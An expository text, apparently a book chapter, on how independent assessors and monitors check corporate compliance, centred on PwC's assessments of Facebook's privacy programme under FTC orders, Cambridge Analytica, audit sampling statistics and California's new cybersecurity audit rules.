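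Bromwich asked for documents on 22 October and received the first of them on 21 November. *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al* (Cote, 2014) records that by January Apple had given him 303 pages and 13 hours of interviews with 11 people. Seven of the 11 were lawyers, and Apple's outside lawyers attended every interview. He had asked to meet senior executives and board members but had seen only one of each. In December Apple also scheduled second interviews with two people he had not asked to see again. MacTrast's *Ebook antitrust monitor fires back* (2013) quotes him as saying that Apple had given him "far less access" than he had received over a similar period in three other monitorships.

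In a letter to Bromwich on 22 November, Apple (2013) claimed through its lawyers that it had already gone "far above and beyond" what the judgment required. It also objected to his $1,100 hourly fee and argued that early interviews were premature because he was supposed to review its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. The 90-day period might justify waiting to judge the new policies, but it does not explain why Apple delayed supplying the old ones for a month. Cote refused to suspend the monitoring or disqualify Bromwich.

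The Second Circuit appeals court also left the monitoring in place in *United States of America v. Apple Inc* (2014), but confirmed a limit on it. Bromwich could demand only documents and interviews relevant to Apple's compliance programme, and could not investigate whether employees were obeying the law. A relevance limit also applies at Facebook, but it should exclude much less, because the assessor has to judge whether each part of the privacy programme works in practice.

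No single item in the Apple record proves obstruction, since the court's order allowed lawyers to attend interviews and a company may need time to find old training slides. Taken together, the items are more worrying. Delay would do more damage at Facebook, where the assessor must finish within 60 days of the end of the reporting period. Waiting a month for a document would use up half that time.

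Samples the company has hand-picked are harder to notice than late documents. One warning sign is that every file looks complete while employees describe a much messier process. The assessor can test for this by asking, without warning, for a few records by number and timing the reply. If a record that anyone with an account could open takes a week to arrive, someone is probably checking or correcting it first. The assessor should raise a pattern like this at its next quarterly private meeting with the independent directors, not save it for the final report.

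### Reporting a limit on scope

If the company still withholds something important, the assessor has to say so in the report. The assessor must explain why its evidence is sufficient for each finding, and it cannot do that for something it was unable to examine. Accountants in this position qualify their opinion, or decline to give one if the missing evidence could affect too much of what they are assessing.

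Suppose an assessor asks for 60 incident files and Facebook provides 41, claiming privilege over the rest. The report should state those numbers, the dates, Facebook's reason and whether Facebook offered the facts in another form. The FTC needs these details to decide whether the privilege claim was reasonable, since an unreasonable refusal would breach the order. If the 19 missing files concern the most serious incidents, the assessor should reach no conclusion about incident response as a whole, even if the other 41 look good.

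Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, reported a limit of this kind at Volkswagen, where he audited compliance after the diesel emissions scandal. In his first annual report, he disagreed with some of the company's claims of privilege and work product, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen's compliance monitor urges greater transparency* (2018). Volkswagen had used such claims to black out parts of documents it gave him. stol.it's *US-Kontrolleur fordert höhere Transparenz von Volkswagen* adds that he wanted the matter settled promptly in the next reporting period so he could do his job effectively, and that the company promised improvements. With a deadline like that, an assessor can check in the next report whether the matter was settled.

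Outsiders know about the dispute because that report was public. Thompson also wrote a report under Volkswagen's criminal plea agreement, but Volkswagen's *Independent monitor* says that report is confidential under the agreement's terms. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* shows that the list of key documents is blacked out in the released version of the 2021 Facebook assessment by the consulting firm Protiviti. A company spokesman said that the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from the company and the assessor, to protect confidential commercial information. Some document titles may well reveal business plans, but the FTC could safely publish the number of requests that a company refused.

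## Why company statements are not enough

An assessor can receive every document it asks for and still do little more than repeat the company's account of itself. The 2020 order bars the assessor from basing any finding about Facebook primarily on management's assertions. That rule responds to experience under the 2012 order, when Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor. PwC concluded in 2013, 2015 and 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working. In the same years, data on up to 87 million users reached Cambridge Analytica.

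### How PwC built its reports

PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2013) covered the order's first 180 days, up to 11 February 2013. PwC (2015) and PwC (2017) followed the same plan for the next two two-year periods. The privacy group EPIC sued the FTC in 2018 to obtain the reports and related records, and the public copies are heavily redacted.

Each assessment started from a claim by Facebook that accountants call management's assertion. In the first report, two Facebook lawyers declared that the company had a comprehensive privacy programme and that its controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. The FTC had told the assessor to certify almost the same thing.

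The lawyers also set out nine criteria for judging the programme, covering matters such as naming responsible employees, assessing risks, training staff and choosing service providers. One criterion was that Facebook gave outside app developers personal information only for purposes it had told users about, and with the individual's "implicit or explicit consent".

Facebook listed the controls it had chosen for each criterion. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) put the number at 61. PwC then tested the controls and recorded the results in tables, which fill 56 of the first report's 79 pages. Readers of the public version cannot see these tables. When Facebook (2013) sent the report to the FTC, it asked the agency to keep the details confidential because they might help hackers and competitors.

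PwC described three kinds of test: inquiry (asking staff how a control works), observation (watching them carry it out) and inspection (examining documents and records). According to Facebook's cover letter, a team of 13 spent 15 weeks at the company's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. The public version does not show how much of this work went beyond asking Facebook's staff questions and reading what they had written.

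PwC concluded that the controls had operated with sufficient effectiveness "in all material respects", judged against the programme that Facebook had described in its own assertion. PwC said it was not responsible for whether Facebook complied with privacy law. The FTC had also asked why the controls suited a company of Facebook's size and activities. PwC answered that Facebook's management had taken these into account when it wrote the criteria.

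### What happened during the three periods

| Period | PwC's overall conclusion | Events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to February 2013 | Favourable | Seven device makers had access to user data, and apps could collect data about users' friends |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | Favourable | Facebook disclosed a bug that had exposed contact details, and a quiz app collected the data that went to Cambridge Analytica |
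| February 2015 to February 2017 | Favourable | Facebook learned of the transfer and accepted assurances that the data was gone |

Until 2015, an app could ask a Facebook user for data about their friends, who might never have heard of the app. A friend who hadn't changed the default settings had arguably given "implicit" consent. If so, PwC could have tested any number of apps against Facebook's criterion and found nothing wrong.

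The quiz app used this access, so most of the people whose data it took had never installed it. The developer then broke Facebook's rules by passing the data on. Facebook had controls to detect misuse by developers. The two examples it gave PwC were user complaints and a check for apps without a working link to a privacy policy. Neither would have detected a developer who had a working link and sold data without users noticing.

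The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018), like most press coverage, focused on the 2017 report. But the app collected much of its data in 2014, so the 2015 assessment had a better chance of detecting the collection. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook's data practices were A-OK* points out that Facebook learned of the transfer during the period the 2017 report covered, but it is unclear whether the company told PwC.

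Facebook (2013) told the FTC that a bug in its tool for downloading personal data had exposed the contact information of 6.2 million users, and that the company had notified each of them. A good privacy programme can still have a serious bug, and a quick response is some evidence that the programme works. Cambridge Analytica is harder to excuse because it revealed weaknesses in the design of the controls, which PwC was supposed to judge.

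### The warning in the first report

PwC did find one of the problems. In 2013, seven device makers were using Facebook data to offer a version of Facebook on their phones, under agreements from 2010 or earlier. According to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018), PwC tested the partnerships with Microsoft and BlackBerry maker Research in Motion and found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these partners followed its data policies. PwC also warned that the lack of monitoring made it harder to detect badly implemented privacy settings in the partners' apps.

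Facebook's public statements at the time were more positive. Ortutay's *Facebook: Audit finds privacy practices sufficient* (Associated Press, 2013) reports that the company's chief privacy officer for policy said the assessment confirmed that the controls were "working as intended". Facebook withheld the full report and the details of its shortcomings. The warning was also missing from the version the FTC released in June 2018, so the public learned of it only that November, when Senator Ron Wyden shared a letter from Facebook. By then, Facebook had made similar deals with dozens of other device makers. TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "subsequently" addressed the issues, without giving a date.

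PwC's overall conclusion stayed favourable, and in the letter to Wyden, Facebook called the finding an "exception" to a positive assessment. PwC's reasoning is not public, but the form of the report made it easy to treat the warning as a minor detail.

Assessors can find it difficult to decide which failures are material. An auditor of company accounts can compare a $2 million error with the year's profit, but an assessor has no common unit for comparing, for example, unmonitored access to users' data with an employee's missed training session. If the assessor simply counts the controls that passed, the two failures count equally. Outsiders can't tell whether PwC did this, but an opinion on 60-odd controls taken together would tend to hide one bad result.

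The wording of the criteria also helped Facebook. The criterion for developers covered the conditions for handing over data, and the one for service providers covered choosing capable firms and putting privacy terms in their contracts. Read literally, none of the nine criteria required Facebook to check what outsiders did with the data afterwards, so it could fail to monitor the device makers and still meet its own criteria.

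Even under the 2012 order's certification clause, PwC could have qualified its opinion by writing that the controls were effective except for the monitoring of device makers. The problem would then have appeared on the page a busy official was most likely to read.

### The charge of circularity

PwC had also assessed Google under a similar order. A month after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, published the most detailed criticism of such assessments. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) argued that they can be circular, because the assessor relies on management's assertion that the company has a reasonable privacy programme to certify that it has one.

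She also borrowed an image from a security expert writing about a different certificate. In it, the company designs its own high-jump bar, sets its height and jumps over it, and the certifier confirms that the jump took place. This complaint differs slightly from the circular version, in which nobody watches the jump. Here the certifier watches carefully, but a successful jump proves very little because the bar may be 20 centimetres off the ground.

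The difference matters because better evidence would fix only the circular version. Gray gave examples of both. For weak testing, she quoted another expert's example of a company that requires strong passwords. An assessor could simply confirm that the written policy exists, but trying to set up an account with a weak password would be a stronger test. For the low bar, she listed things that the public versions gave no sign of covering, such as a map of where users' data went or a check of the privacy promises that executives made in public. She thought this approach would rarely find a company's blind spots, since most FTC privacy cases arise from problems that the company overlooked or did not properly disclose.

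Gray also complained that the checklists used at Google and Facebook bore no resemblance to the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, a standard that US and Canadian accounting institutes had developed. That overstates the difference for Facebook. Several of its nine criteria follow the principles closely, and the one on app developers is almost a copy, including the words "implicit or explicit consent". Using the outside standard would therefore not have closed the loophole for friends' data, which came from that standard. Gray's complaint is stronger on the detail of the controls. The standard gives extensive examples of controls, but Facebook's list is redacted, so nobody can tell how many it adopted.

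Gray's comparison with Ireland is more telling. The Irish data protection regulator reviewed Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and, by her account, required 45 specific privacy changes. Facebook cited this review in its cover letter to the FTC as a foundation for its programme. The two exercises are not equivalent, because the Irish regulator was examining the company under European law, but its review showed that an outsider could identify specific things for Facebook to fix.

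Two earlier critics had focused on what people could expect from an "assessment". Hoofnagle (2016), a law professor at Berkeley, explained that accountants use the word for a less intense evaluation than an audit, a distinction few people outside the profession knew. He also wondered how a 22-page report could cover everything Google did with personal information. The privacy consultant Robert Gellman warned the FTC, in comments on its Uber settlement, that an assessment "can be worthless" if the company has too much control over it. IAPP (2018), the privacy professionals' association, published a commentary that distinguished an audit, which uses criteria fixed in advance, from an assessment, which uses a standard the company sets.

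FTC officials had encouraged the confusion. When the Google and Facebook orders were new, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau said that auditors would make sure the companies were keeping the promises in their privacy policies. Changing the name would not have helped much, because even a firm that carried out a full audit would have judged Facebook against nine criteria that Facebook had designed.

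The correspondence about companies that Facebook had bought illustrates Gellman's worry about control. In June 2015, FTC staff asked for PwC to verify in detail how far its assessment had covered each of them. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", but offered to speak to the FTC directly. It explained that it had left out affiliates that still ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. When the FTC asked for similar clarification of the scope of the 2017 report, PwC replied that it had read Facebook's answer and found it consistent with the report's description of the controls, which PwC had tested.

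### The case for PwC

Starting from a client's claim is normal and need not be circular, because the assessor can test the claim. The managers of a listed company assert that its accounts are accurate, and the auditor then looks for evidence of errors in them. PwC's 2013 *Report of Independent Accountants* on Custom Audiences, a Facebook advertising product, also begins with management's assertion, which PwC examined.

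PwC can also point to the 2012 order, in which the FTC asked for a professional who used "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession". PwC worked under the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ("Attestation" here means the accountant's examination of a claim and report on it, not just a manager's statement.) Gray accepts that these standards recommended the detailed privacy principles but did not require them. She also notes that courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, here the FTC. The agency could have objected to the form of the first report before PwC used it twice more.

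Professional standards apply to an assessment's criteria as well as its form. Gray cites an accounting rule that the criteria must not omit factors that would alter the conclusion, and an international standard under which criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. Privacy criteria that do not clearly require a company to monitor the recipients of users' data might fail either test. The law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy alleged in a lawsuit that PwC had improperly certified the programme from 2013 to 2017. Judging that allegation would require PwC's contract and test results.

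On the public evidence, PwC probably delivered the kind of report the FTC had ordered. It deserves some credit for finding the device-maker problem and telling the agency. Its clean opinion is harder to defend, because under accounting practice PwC could have said that most of the programme worked but one important part did not.

An FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, later said that the agency's enforcement went far beyond any one assessment. The FTC could demand reports from Facebook in addition to PwC's assessments, and Gray suggested that it use this power to conduct its own assessments. When staff sent questions in 2013, however, Gibson Dunn (2013) replied for Facebook that the order did not require the company to answer interrogatories, and that many of the questions fell outside the order's scope. Facebook answered anyway, as a courtesy, but an agency that has to negotiate over its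 questions is likely to rely on the assessor's report.

A clean report can also make enforcement harder. In 2015 FTC Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the agency's case against LifeLock, an identity-protection company, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. By that reasoning, a company could use even a weak assessment as a defence, which would make it worse than no assessment.

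### What the rule fixes

The failures at Facebook happened because the standard was vague, the company chose the controls, and the tests were weak. A rule against relying on management's statements mainly addresses the weak tests.

The 2020 rule would have made the most difference in the aftermath of Cambridge Analytica. If PwC had asked whether the data was gone, Facebook could have said yes. Under the rule, the assessor would have had to ask for evidence, and would have discovered that Facebook was itself relying on assurances from others. Taken literally, the rule covers only statements by Facebook's management, so an assessor might still accept a developer's letter saying it had deleted the data, though a sensible assessor would be just as suspicious of the letter.

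Company documents raise a similar problem. As the password example shows, a policy is a management statement in writing, and so is a slide describing how reviewers check new products. An assessor who replaces 65 interviews with policy documents therefore gains little independence. A log that a computer created automatically at the time is much better evidence. The rule still allows managers' statements as a starting point and as support, and an assessor could hardly understand a large company without them.

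The rule does not address controls that the company chose badly. An assessor could take a full list of active apps from Facebook's systems, visit every privacy-policy link and find that 99 per cent of them work, all without relying on a manager's word, and still learn almost nothing about whether developers are selling data. Facebook's contracts gave it a stronger control, the right to audit developers. A former employee, Sandy Parakilas, said he tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use this right and failed. An assessor would find that omission only by asking which controls were missing.

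A vague standard needs a remedy other than better evidence. In the case of friends' data, better evidence would have shown only that apps received the data, which Facebook did not dispute. PwC lacked a rule on whether a friend's silence counted as consent. The regulator has to settle such questions in the order, or at least require the assessor to explain its choice.

The rule would not have changed the device-maker finding either. PwC already had evidence that contradicted Facebook's favourable picture, and still gave a favourable opinion. The newer duty to identify gaps and weaknesses is more useful here, because the assessor has to report them even if the rest of the programme is good. Protiviti reported such gaps in 2021, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. The regulator still has to follow up on each one. The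 FTC received PwC's full report in April 2013, more than five years before Wyden made the warning about device makers public.

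## Sampling and testing the controls

The FTC's 2020 order barred Facebook's assessor from relying "primarily on assertions or attestations" by management and required the assessor to sign a statement that it had not done so. The statement proves little by itself, but the FTC can check it against the assessor's working papers.

The word "primarily" is open to interpretation. One way to apply it is to disregard everything that managers told the assessor and check whether the remaining evidence supports the finding. An assessor could probably comply, technically, by interviewing forty engineers, since most engineers are not management and the FTC accepts interviews as evidence. But the duty to explain is more demanding than the ban, because the assessor would still have to explain why forty people's recollections are enough to show that a control worked for two years.

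The FTC set no sample sizes. It only told the assessor to use generally accepted professional standards, and accountants have the most detailed ones. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers sampling in audits of listed companies. It was not written for privacy assessors, but most of it works as well for privacy reviews as for invoices. Accountants have also used such guidance outside financial audits. Until the end of 2016, the PCAOB's *AT Section 601 paragraph 48* told those checking a company's compliance with rules to consider the profession's guidance on audit sampling.

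### Five kinds of evidence

Under the order, each outside company that receives user data for its own app or website must certify every year that it follows Facebook's platform terms, and must state what it uses each type of data for. If one fails to certify, Facebook must end its access after a grace period of at most 30 days. Here are five ways the assessor could check whether Facebook cuts off these companies, from weakest to strongest.

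| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the partnerships manager whether staff cut off late partners | The manager may be mistaken, or may want the programme to look good |
| Observation | Watch an employee cut off a late partner | People follow procedures more carefully when an assessor is in the room |
| Inspection | Read the access log of a partner that missed the deadline | The log may be incomplete, or the company may have chosen a convenient partner |
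| Repeating the control | Work out from the raw records which partners should have lost access, and compare the answer with Facebook's | The assessor may repeat a mistake in the control's design |
| Direct technical test | Request user data through a test partner account whose certification has lapsed | The result holds only for the day of the test |

PwC's reports on Facebook described testing controls only by inquiry, observation and inspection. Auditors conventionally consider repeating a control to be stronger evidence than any of these. A direct technical test goes further because it checks whether data gets out, regardless of whether staff followed the procedure. Accountants make a similar distinction between testing the controls over payments and checking the payments themselves. Where a risk is significant, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, since renumbered, requires auditors to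 check the underlying items directly.

The ranking is only a rough guide. Even if the test account gets no data today, late partners may have been getting data fourteen months ago, and an ordinary access log could show whether they were. For a two-year assessment, it usually makes sense to combine a technical test with logs from the whole period.

### Turning each clause into a test

The assessor begins by breaking each clause of the order into statements that are either true or false for a single item. For the privacy review that Facebook must conduct before each launch, this gives the following questions:

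- Did a review take place, and did it end before the first user received the product?
- Did it cover the risks, the safeguards, and whether users received enough notice and, if necessary, gave consent?
- Does the record contain the decision?
- If the reviewers approved the product on condition that engineers added a safeguard, did the engineers add it before launch?

Assessors could easily leave out the last question, because the review file can look perfect without an answer to it. When several controls have to work together to reduce a risk, the PCAOB tells auditors to treat them as one. Suppose that 97 per cent of launches get a proper review, and that engineers build the required safeguards in 97 per cent of cases. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, about 94 per cent of launches pass both tests, so the combined failure rate is about 6 per cent, roughly twice that of either control.

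Other clauses need different lists and different tests:

| Duty in the order | List of items to test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off partners that do not certify | Every partner with access to user data | Compare certification dates with access logs |
| Check partners' compliance at least once a year | Every partner with access to user data | Read the results of Facebook's scans and audits, and repeat some of them |
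| Limit employees' access to stored user data to those who need it | Every employee permission | Compare permissions with current jobs, and try to open a table from an account that has no need of it |
| Train all employees every year | Everyone on the payroll | Match the payroll to the training records |
| Bind service providers by contract to protect data | Every supplier that receives user data | Match payments to signed contracts |

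A computer can run some of these comparisons on the whole list. If the assessor can match every payroll entry to the training records in an afternoon, there is no reason to check only a sample of 60 employees. Sampling is for work that a person has to do item by item, such as reading a review and judging whether it dealt with the real risks.

Some controls don't suit sampling. The annual risk assessment happens only twice in a two-year period, so the assessor should read both. The PCAOB notes that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documents. Sampling probably can't test, for example, whether privacy reviewers feel free to refuse a launch that a senior executive wants. The assessor would have to look at who sets the reviewers' pay, talk to them privately, and find out what happened the last time one of them refused.

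### Checking that the list is complete

A hypothetical company's register might list 2,400 privacy reviews over two years. Before choosing a sample, the assessor has to find out whether the register includes every launch that needed a review.

Suppose that product teams also launched 200 features without telling the privacy staff. There would then be 2,600 launches, and 7.7 per cent of them would have had no review. The assessor could read all 2,400 files in the register, find every one excellent, and never learn of the other 200 launches.

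Accountants have the same problem with unrecorded sales. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and suggests starting from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents. The auditor can then look for shipments that have no matching sale in the accounts.

The equivalent for privacy reviews is the log of code releases. Engineers may release code tens of thousands of times in two years, mostly to fix small faults, so the assessor needs to filter the log. For example, it could keep only the releases that add a type of user data, change who can see user data or send it somewhere new, and then group those that belong to the same launch. If the assessor draws 59 launches at random from this list and looks for each in the register, it has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 200 that are missing.

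The assessor should also check the filter. If the company's engineers write it, they may leave out a whole product line by accident or on purpose. The assessor should run the search itself, compare the total with another count, and read a few of the releases the filter discarded. It should also use the date users first received the feature. Companies often install code weeks before they switch it on, so the release date could make a timely review look late.

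The order also covers new practices, and an assessor who checks only code releases will miss some of them. A company can start using old data for a new purpose, or share it under a new contract, without releasing any product. To find these changes, the assessor can compare the register with signed data-sharing agreements, new partner permissions and public announcements.

Checking in the other direction, from the register to the live product, is also useful. Reviewers may have approved a feature that collects a user's city, while the version that launched collects the exact location. The register would be complete even though the review didn't cover the version that launched.

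### How many reviews to test

If the register turns out to be complete and checking one review against the product takes four hours, checking all 2,400 would take one person about five years. Checking 59 would take about 30 working days.

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Suppose that exactly 5 per cent of the reviews are defective, or 120 out of 2,400. The chance that a randomly chosen review is sound is 0.95. The chance that two are both sound is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the chance that n of them are all sound is 0.95ⁿ. This falls as the sample grows:

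- With 58 reviews, the chance of a clean sample is 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051.
- With 59 reviews, it is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

If 5 per cent or more of the reviews were defective, the chance of finding no defective ones in a sample of 59 would be less than 5 per cent. This is what an assessor means by saying that a clean sample supports a failure rate below 5 per cent "at 95 per cent confidence". The probability that the true rate is below 5 per cent also depends on how good the programme seemed before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

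The formula treats each choice as if the assessor could pick the same review twice. Without repeats, the chance of a clean sample falls slightly, from 4.8 to 4.7 per cent. The assessor would still need a sample of 59 if there were 24,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors that the number of items has virtually no effect on sample size unless that number is very small.

By the same reasoning, when a sample of n items contains no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

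| Reviews tested, all sound | Failure rate could still be as high as | Defective reviews out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 271 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 119 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 47 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 24 |

Auditors often test only 25 items, which can be reasonable in an audit of accounts despite these figures. Before testing, the auditor decides on the highest failure rate it will accept, called the tolerable rate. The PCAOB suggests 5 per cent or less if the auditor is relying heavily on the sample, and 10 per cent or more if other tests support the same conclusion. It also mentions a 5 to 10 per cent risk of wrongly trusting the control. With a tolerable rate of 10 per cent and a 10 per cent risk, testing 22 items is enough if none fail.

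An auditor who accepts that much uncertainty about a control can still check the company's cash with its bank. A privacy assessor seldom has other evidence that conclusive, so stopping at a sample of 25 is harder to justify.

Even 5 per cent may be too lenient for some products, because the reviews that could be defective, up to 119 of them, might include some for children's apps. The assessor can therefore divide the list. Suppose 180 of the 2,400 reviews are for products that the FTC treats as a material risk, including those aimed at minors or involving health, financial or biometric data. The assessor reads all 180 and a random sample of the remaining 2,220. With a sample of 60, the number in the PCAOB's example, the total is 240 reviews, or about six months' work for one person. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they should not accept sampling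 risk.

The assessor has more to test when a safeguard changes during the two years. If Facebook revises a safeguard, the FTC requires the assessor to judge the new version for the time it was in use and to explain the basis separately. Suppose that the invented company replaces its review form after a year. A sample of 60 split evenly between the two forms has only 30 reviews of each, and 30 clean reviews can only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. To support a claim of 5 per cent for each form, the assessor needs about 60 reviews from each year.

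The sample must also be random for these calculations to apply. The assessor should draw it by computer from the whole period and record the method, so that the FTC could draw the same sample again. The assessor should not send the company the list weeks in advance, because the company could use that time to fill in missing forms.

### Finding one bad partner

Random sampling measures common failures well but is poor at finding a rare one. Suppose a company shares data with 150 partners and one of them is secretly selling the data. A random sample of 25 leaves out 125 of the 150, so it misses that partner 83 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of including that partner, the assessor would have to examine 143 of them.

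A clean report on the 25 could be accurate and still leave users at risk. The failure rate among partners is under 1 per cent, well below any tolerable rate an auditor would normally use, but a single failure can do serious harm. One quiz app on Facebook collected the data that went to Cambridge Analytica.

The assessor therefore needs to choose some partners because they look suspicious. It might rank partners by how much data they receive, whether they hold data on people who never used their app, whether their requests have suddenly increased, and whether they asked for data their product doesn't seem to need. The ranking would also take complaints and late certifications into account.

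Suppose the assessor examines the top 20 partners in this ranking and 25 of the other 130, chosen at random. If the ranking has a 60 per cent chance of putting the bad partner in the top 20, the assessor misses it about 32 per cent of the time. A purely random sample of 45 would miss it 70 per cent of the time.

If the ranking were worthless, so that the bad partner was equally likely to be anywhere on it, the combined method would miss that partner 70 per cent of the time, the same as choosing all 45 at random. A misleading ranking can do worse than random choice, because a partner that knows the criteria may take care to look ordinary. Assessors therefore have good reason to keep the random part and to change the criteria from one assessment to the next.

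The assessor must keep the two groups apart in its calculations. It uses the random group to estimate how many of the 130 partners that group came from have broken the rules, then adds the known cases among the 20 suspicious partners. If 4 of those 20 have broken the rules, the assessor adds four to the estimate. It should not conclude that 20 per cent of all partners have broken them.

An assessor who selects the bad partner must still detect the abuse. Reading the partner's certification would be useless, because a dishonest partner will certify whatever it needs to. A better test is to create fictional users, each with an email address that appears nowhere else, and let the partner collect their data. If another company emails one of those addresses, the data has probably leaked. But the test can miss abuse, because a partner could sell the data without anyone emailing those addresses.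 If the test detects abuse half the time, a random sample of 25 partners has only about an 8 per cent chance of exposing the bad one.

### Classifying exceptions

At the invented company, the assessor checks its random sample of 60 reviews and finds two problems. The reviewers approved one feature two days after launch, and another review has an entry in the register but nobody can find the file.

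A missing file counts as an exception. Under the PCAOB's approach, an auditor who cannot test an item should ordinarily count it as a failure and consider why. Replacing the missing file with one from another review would bias the sample, because companies are more likely to be missing records of work they did badly or not at all.

The assessor should record the late review as an exception even if the company replies that the review found nothing wrong and so no user suffered, because the test was whether reviews happen before launch. The company could well be right about the lack of harm, and the assessor should note separately that it found none. The PCAOB recognises that a missed control does not always lead to an error, just as a payment without a signature may still be proper. The assessor should treat a missing review the same way if staff complete it after the assessor asks for it.

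The assessor can make this second judgement by checking the live product at the same time as the file. The two results should be reported separately, because a product with a perfect file may still share too much data, and one with no file may be harmless.

The cause of an exception can matter more than the number of exceptions. The PCAOB distinguishes carelessness and misunderstood instructions from deliberate violations, which call for a broader look at what else might be wrong. One review that a manager falsely dated would probably be more worrying than three honest delays, because the assessor would have to doubt the other dates that this manager could have changed.

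Knowing the cause also shows where to look next. Suppose the late feature went out through an "urgent launch" button that lets a team skip the queue. The system has logged every use of the button, 85 in all. The assessor should examine all 85, because another random sample of launches would include very few of them. If teams never completed a review for 50 of these launches, the company has a serious weakness that the original sample barely revealed.

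### Extending the work or reaching a conclusion

Two exceptions in a sample of 60 is a failure rate of 3.3 per cent, but a count that low could be due to chance even if the true rate is above the limit of 5 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 5 per cent, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer exceptions about 42 per cent of the time. If it were about 10 per cent, that would happen about 1 time in 20. The assessor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 10 per cent, or roughly 225 of the 2,220 reviews.

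The PCAOB reaches the same conclusion. It says that with a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, an auditor may accept a sample of 60 with no exceptions, but that two or more may make the risk unacceptably high. It does not say how to treat one exception. By the earlier calculation, one exception in 60 is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7.7 per cent, which is also above the tolerable rate.

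This can be harsh on the company. If only 1 per cent of reviews are defective, a sample of 60 will still contain at least one exception about 45 per cent of the time, so a rule that allowed no exceptions would fail a good programme almost half the time. An assessor can reduce this risk by using a larger sample and allowing some exceptions. One exception in 93 reviews, or two in 124, supports the same 5 per cent limit. Planning from the start to test 93 reviews and allow one exception raises the good programme's chance of passing from 55 to 76 per cent.

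The assessor should choose such a plan before it sees any results. Suppose it tests 60 reviews, finds one exception, and then decides to test 33 more, hoping to end with one exception in 93. This gives a bad programme a second chance to pass. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, the programme passes about 7 per cent of the time instead of 5. Each further extension raises that chance, and a company paying for the work may well press for one.

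Extending the work makes sense when it answers a new question, such as how often teams used the urgent-launch button. An assessor that already knows the control has failed and is looking for a better average should instead report the weakness and spend the remaining time finding out how much damage the failure did.

An assessor could report the result at the invented company in two ways. It could write that it tested a sample of privacy reviews and found the control effective apart from two isolated cases. Or it could write something like this:

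> We compared the register with the company's release log and found no missing launches in a random sample of 60. We read all 180 high-risk reviews and found them sound. We also read a random 60 of the 2,220 reviews for ordinary launches. Of those 60, one review was late and one file was missing. The failure rate for ordinary launches could be as high as 10 per cent, so we cannot conclude that it is below our limit of 5 per cent.

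The longer version lets the FTC see why the evidence was enough for one conclusion but not another, and gives it enough detail to repeat the work. The shorter version's description of the exceptions as "isolated" is a guess, since two exceptions in a random sample of 60 suggest about 74 among the 2,220.

### California's version of the evidence rule

California applies a similar rule to companies that have never broken a consent order. Under its Consumer Privacy Act, many businesses must now have a yearly cybersecurity audit. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) describes a ban on audit findings "relying primarily on assertions or attestations by business management", which is almost the same wording as the FTC's. The business must also give the auditor all relevant facts and must not misrepresent them.

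The report must describe the specific evidence and explain why it justifies the findings, according to Cooley's *Tell Them How You Feel* (2025), which summarised the May 2025 draft of the rules. The agency made no further substantive changes before its board adopted the rules that July. They took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025).

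California's cybersecurity audit rules cover any business that earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Wyrick Robbins' *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* explains that they also cover businesses with revenue above $26,625,000 that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. According to Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026), businesses with revenue above $100 million must finish their first reports by 1 April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by 1 April 2029, and smaller ones by 1 April 2030. The first audits cover 2027, so it is too soon to know how strictly auditors will apply the rules.

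The rules are weaker than the Facebook order in several respects. They cover security but not all of privacy, so an auditor would check whether hackers can reach the data but not whether the company should have collected it. The auditor can also be an employee. Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* notes that the most senior internal auditor must then report to, and be reviewed by, an executive with no direct responsibility for cybersecurity. This gives the auditor some protection from the people under audit, but the company still pays the auditor's salary.

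The California Privacy Protection Agency relaxed other parts of its draft after businesses objected. A business must now give the report to an executive with direct responsibility for the cybersecurity programme, rather than to the board. The report need only cover weaknesses that the auditor thinks increase the risk to personal information. But the agency refused to treat the use of a well-known security framework as equivalent to an audit, because a company can adopt a framework without independent testing.

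Each year, an executive must certify to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor's decisions. The certificate gives the months the audit covered but not the findings.

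## Assessing safety programmes whose failures are rare

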